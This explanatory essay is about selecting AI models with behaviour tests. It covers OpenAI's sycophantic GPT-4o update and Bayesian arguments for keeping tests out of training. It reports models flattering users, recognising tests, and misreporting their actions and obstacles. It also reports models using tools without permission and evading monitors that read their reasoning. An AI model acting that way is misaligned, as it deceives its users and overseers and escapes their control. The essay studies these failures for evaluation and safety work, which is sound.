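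## Using behaviour tests to decide which model is kept or released

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had released the update largely because users who tried it liked it. As on Chatbot Arena, people's preferences were a flawed score, but here they helped decide which model about 500 million people a week would use.

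### An update that users preferred

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company made such updates. Engineers often tested many small changes to the training process separately and then combined them in one model. Training included reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals rated the model's answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

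The company also chose among finished versions. According to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), engineers created many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested these on some users. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

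The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and objected that it prolonged conversations and praised the user too much. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had not told its testers to look specifically for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, and none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

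OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives in ChatGPT. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a poor check on the training because training had rewarded answers that earned a thumbs-up, and the test also counted thumbs-up clicks, among other measures. If flattery earned extra clicks in training, it would probably earn them again in the test.

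Testing each change separately would not have solved this either. Suppose a change can please users through better answers or more flattery, and that the two effects are independent and vary equally from change to change. If engineers keep the most popular changes, half of the average gain in popularity comes from flattery. Combining ten of these changes adds up ten increases in flattery, each perhaps too small for a tester to notice.

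In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Whether this would help depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. HH also did well on daily return visits, so a measure based on those would have favoured it too.

This case is closer to a release decided by a flawed score than the leaderboard errors are. OpenAI released HH from among several candidates because user reactions favoured it. But it is not clear that OpenAI rejected a better candidate. It replaced HH with GG, a version from March, not with another finalist from the April tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

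OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. A developer can also train the model to pass such a test, but the test may then be less useful for deciding what to release.

### Keeping a test out of training

A simple calculation illustrates the difference. A developer has a list of training recipes and trains each candidate with one drawn at random. Only 10% of the resulting candidates are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what the developer intends. The developer's behaviour test passes 90% of aligned candidates and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, the results would be:

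| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90 | 10 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 810 |

If the developer discards every candidate that fails, one that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

**odds after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate if aligned ÷ pass rate if misaligned)**

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which here is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds before the test are 1 to 9, so the odds after it are even.

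Now suppose the developer instead penalises candidates during training whenever they fail the test, and that a tiny change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass without making it aligned. Training would then probably turn misaligned models that fail into misaligned models that pass. Almost every candidate would pass, but only about 10% of them would be aligned.

The 50% figure follows from the assumptions, but the 10% figure is a prediction about training, and the penalty might align some models that would otherwise have been misaligned. Still, the example shows why using a test as a final check is not just a milder form of training on it. Training changes a model in whatever direction most easily improves its result, whereas a final check only determines whether the model is kept.

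A final check can't compensate for recipes that rarely produce aligned models, or for a weak test. If 1% of candidates are aligned, and aligned candidates pass only twice as often as misaligned ones, the odds that a passing candidate is aligned are 1/99 × 2 = 2/99, a probability of about 2%.

Combining several weak tests could work better. Seven independent tests with a likelihood ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 2⁷ = 128, which raises the probability from 2% after one test to 56% after all seven. This would be expensive, however, because only about one candidate in 118 would pass all seven if aligned candidates pass each test 90% of the time and misaligned ones 45%. The tests are also unlikely to be independent, because a misaligned model that can recognise one test and behave well in it can probably do the same in the others.

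### First to pass or best of many

A developer may have to discard many candidates before one passes. If the candidates are independent, this doesn't make the one that passes less likely to be aligned. In the original example, 18% of candidates pass and half of those are aligned. The chance that the first *n* − 1 candidates fail and the next one passes is 0.82^(*n*−1) × 0.18. The chance that this happens and the passing candidate is aligned is 0.82^(*n*−1) × 0.09. The second probability is half the first for every *n*, so the passing candidate has a 50% chance of being aligned however many failed before it.

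Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates works differently. Suppose the test gives a numerical score with normally distributed noise, and a pass mark halfway between the average scores of aligned and misaligned candidates gives the same 90% and 10% pass rates. In a second version, 1% of all candidates are misaligned but recognise the test, behave perfectly during it, and outscore everyone else. The table gives the chance that the chosen candidate is aligned.

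| Rule | No candidate recognises the test | 1% recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first to pass | 50% | 47% |
| Take the best of 100 | 98% | 36% |
| Take the best of 500 | Over 99% | Under 1% |

If noise is the only problem, choosing the best of many candidates works much better than keeping the first to pass, because a very high score is stronger evidence of alignment than a bare pass. With the rare flaw, this advantage disappears. As with the rare bug in a hyperparameter search, a larger search is more likely to include an affected candidate, which is then always chosen. Under the first-to-pass rule, only about 5% of the candidates that pass are affected, however many the developer trains.

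This protection depends on a pass mark that ordinary candidates can reach. If the developer raises it until only one ordinary candidate in 1,000 passes, 91% of the candidates that pass will have recognised the test. A very strict pass mark therefore has much the same effect as choosing the best-scoring of many candidates.

Even with a moderate pass mark, a long run of failures makes a later pass less convincing if the developer isn't sure how good the recipes are. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that 20% of candidates are aligned or that none are. If the first candidate passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. If ten candidates fail and the eleventh passes, the chance is only 19%. The test is just as accurate, but the failures suggest that none of the recipes work.

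Redesigning the training recipe after each failure can weaken the test. Suppose a candidate fails because it lied about unfinished work, and the developer adds training examples that resemble the test. The next candidate may be more honest in general, or only in situations like those examples. If such revisions raise the pass rate of misaligned candidates from 10% to 50% and change nothing else, the chance that a passing candidate is aligned falls from 50% to 17%.

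Real development is usually closer to this than to independent draws, since engineers use earlier results to decide what to try next. It may still do much less damage than training directly on the test. A team that sees a few dozen results has far less information to exploit than a training process that adjusts the model after every batch of answers. Experience with Kaggle and ImageNet also suggests people can reuse a test many times without ruining it, though neither case involved candidates that might recognise the test and behave differently.

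### When training on the test helps

The argument for keeping a test out of training does not always hold, because training on the test affects both parts of Bayes' rule. It usually lowers the likelihood ratio, but it may also raise the prior by making more candidates aligned. The following table compares three possibilities, with made-up figures for the two kinds of training.

| Use of the test | Aligned before the test | Likelihood ratio | Aligned if it passes | Candidates per pass |
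|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final check only | 10% | 9 | 50% | 5.6 |
| Training that teaches circumvention | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| Training that also teaches alignment | 60% | 1 | 60% | 1 |

In the last row, every candidate passes, so the test no longer provides information. The developer is still better off than with a reliable final check, because most candidates are aligned.

The effect of training a model on a behaviour test may depend on when the training happens. Early on, a model may be too weak to fake good behaviour, so the easiest way to pass a test of honesty could be to become honest. If that honesty persists as the model becomes more capable, early training on the test is worthwhile even if a strong model could easily fake honesty. But if the model has already acquired other aims, the same training might only teach it to hide them. Developers can't easily predict how well a model's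 early tendencies will last.

Using the test as a final check is also expensive, because in this example it takes an average of 5.6 full training runs to get one model that passes. A company that can afford only one run has an 82% chance of being left with a failed model and no replacement. Such a company may do better to use the test in training, or may face strong pressure to release the failed model anyway.

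A developer can also run the test on small trial runs to decide which training recipes to abandon. Suppose aligned models pass 90% of the time and misaligned models pass 10% of the time. If one recipe produces aligned models 30% of the time and another 5%, their pass rates will be 34% and 14%. A model that passes has a 79% chance of being aligned if it came from the first recipe, but only 32% if it came from the second. Concentrating on the better recipe is therefore more efficient than drawing recipes at random until a model passes. However, a third recipe might teach half its models to circumvent the test and make none of them aligned. The other half would pass 10% of the time, giving this recipe the highest pass rate of the three, 55%. To catch this, the developer needs a separate check that wasn't used to choose the recipe.

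Some tests do harm however the developer uses them. A test that rewards models for admitting few mistakes might fail a mostly honest model that reports its small errors and pass a dishonest one that never admits any. If misaligned candidates pass more often than aligned ones, passing is evidence of misalignment (a likelihood ratio below 1), and the developer would do better to choose a candidate without the test.

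Holding a test back from training is most useful when misaligned models could easily learn to pass it and the developer has the resources to discard candidates. User ratings may still be worth including in training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the developer then needs to base the final decision on a measure that doesn't reward flattery the way user ratings can.

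### OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In its May 2025 account of GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that it had used tests of deception more to track progress than to block launches. In September 2026, it gave deception as one reason for not releasing a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to launch the model in October. It was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help.

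Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

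OpenAI had favourable scores for GPT-4o and set aside its testers' doubts, but with GPT-6.1 Astra it gave poor results on behaviour tests priority over the model's greater capability. The reports don't include the scores or the pass mark, so outsiders can't judge how strict the tests were.

Companies have also begun to test a model's behaviour before their own staff use it. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, also includes an alignment assessment before internal deployment. Companies use these assessments to decide whether a model can be used internally, rather than to rank several candidates and keep the one with the best behaviour score. OpenAI's selection of GPT-4o versions was closer to a ranking, because the company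 kept those that scored highest on intelligence and safety together.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses its system card. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

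How much GPT-6.2 Astra's test results prove depends partly on how OpenAI developed it. Zeff reports only that, after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, the company would focus on improving the safety of future models. If OpenAI revised its training to correct the specific failures it had found, good results on the same tests would be weaker evidence than if it had developed GPT-6.2 Astra without using those findings. New tests written after the revisions would be more informative.

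New tests would help less if the model recognises those too. Mowshowitz expects behaviour tests to become more misleading as models improve, and argues that a new model with the same scores as an older one is therefore probably less well aligned. The scores alone can't confirm this. But a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will score well every time the developer repeats that test, so the developer also needs evidence from situations the model takes to be real.
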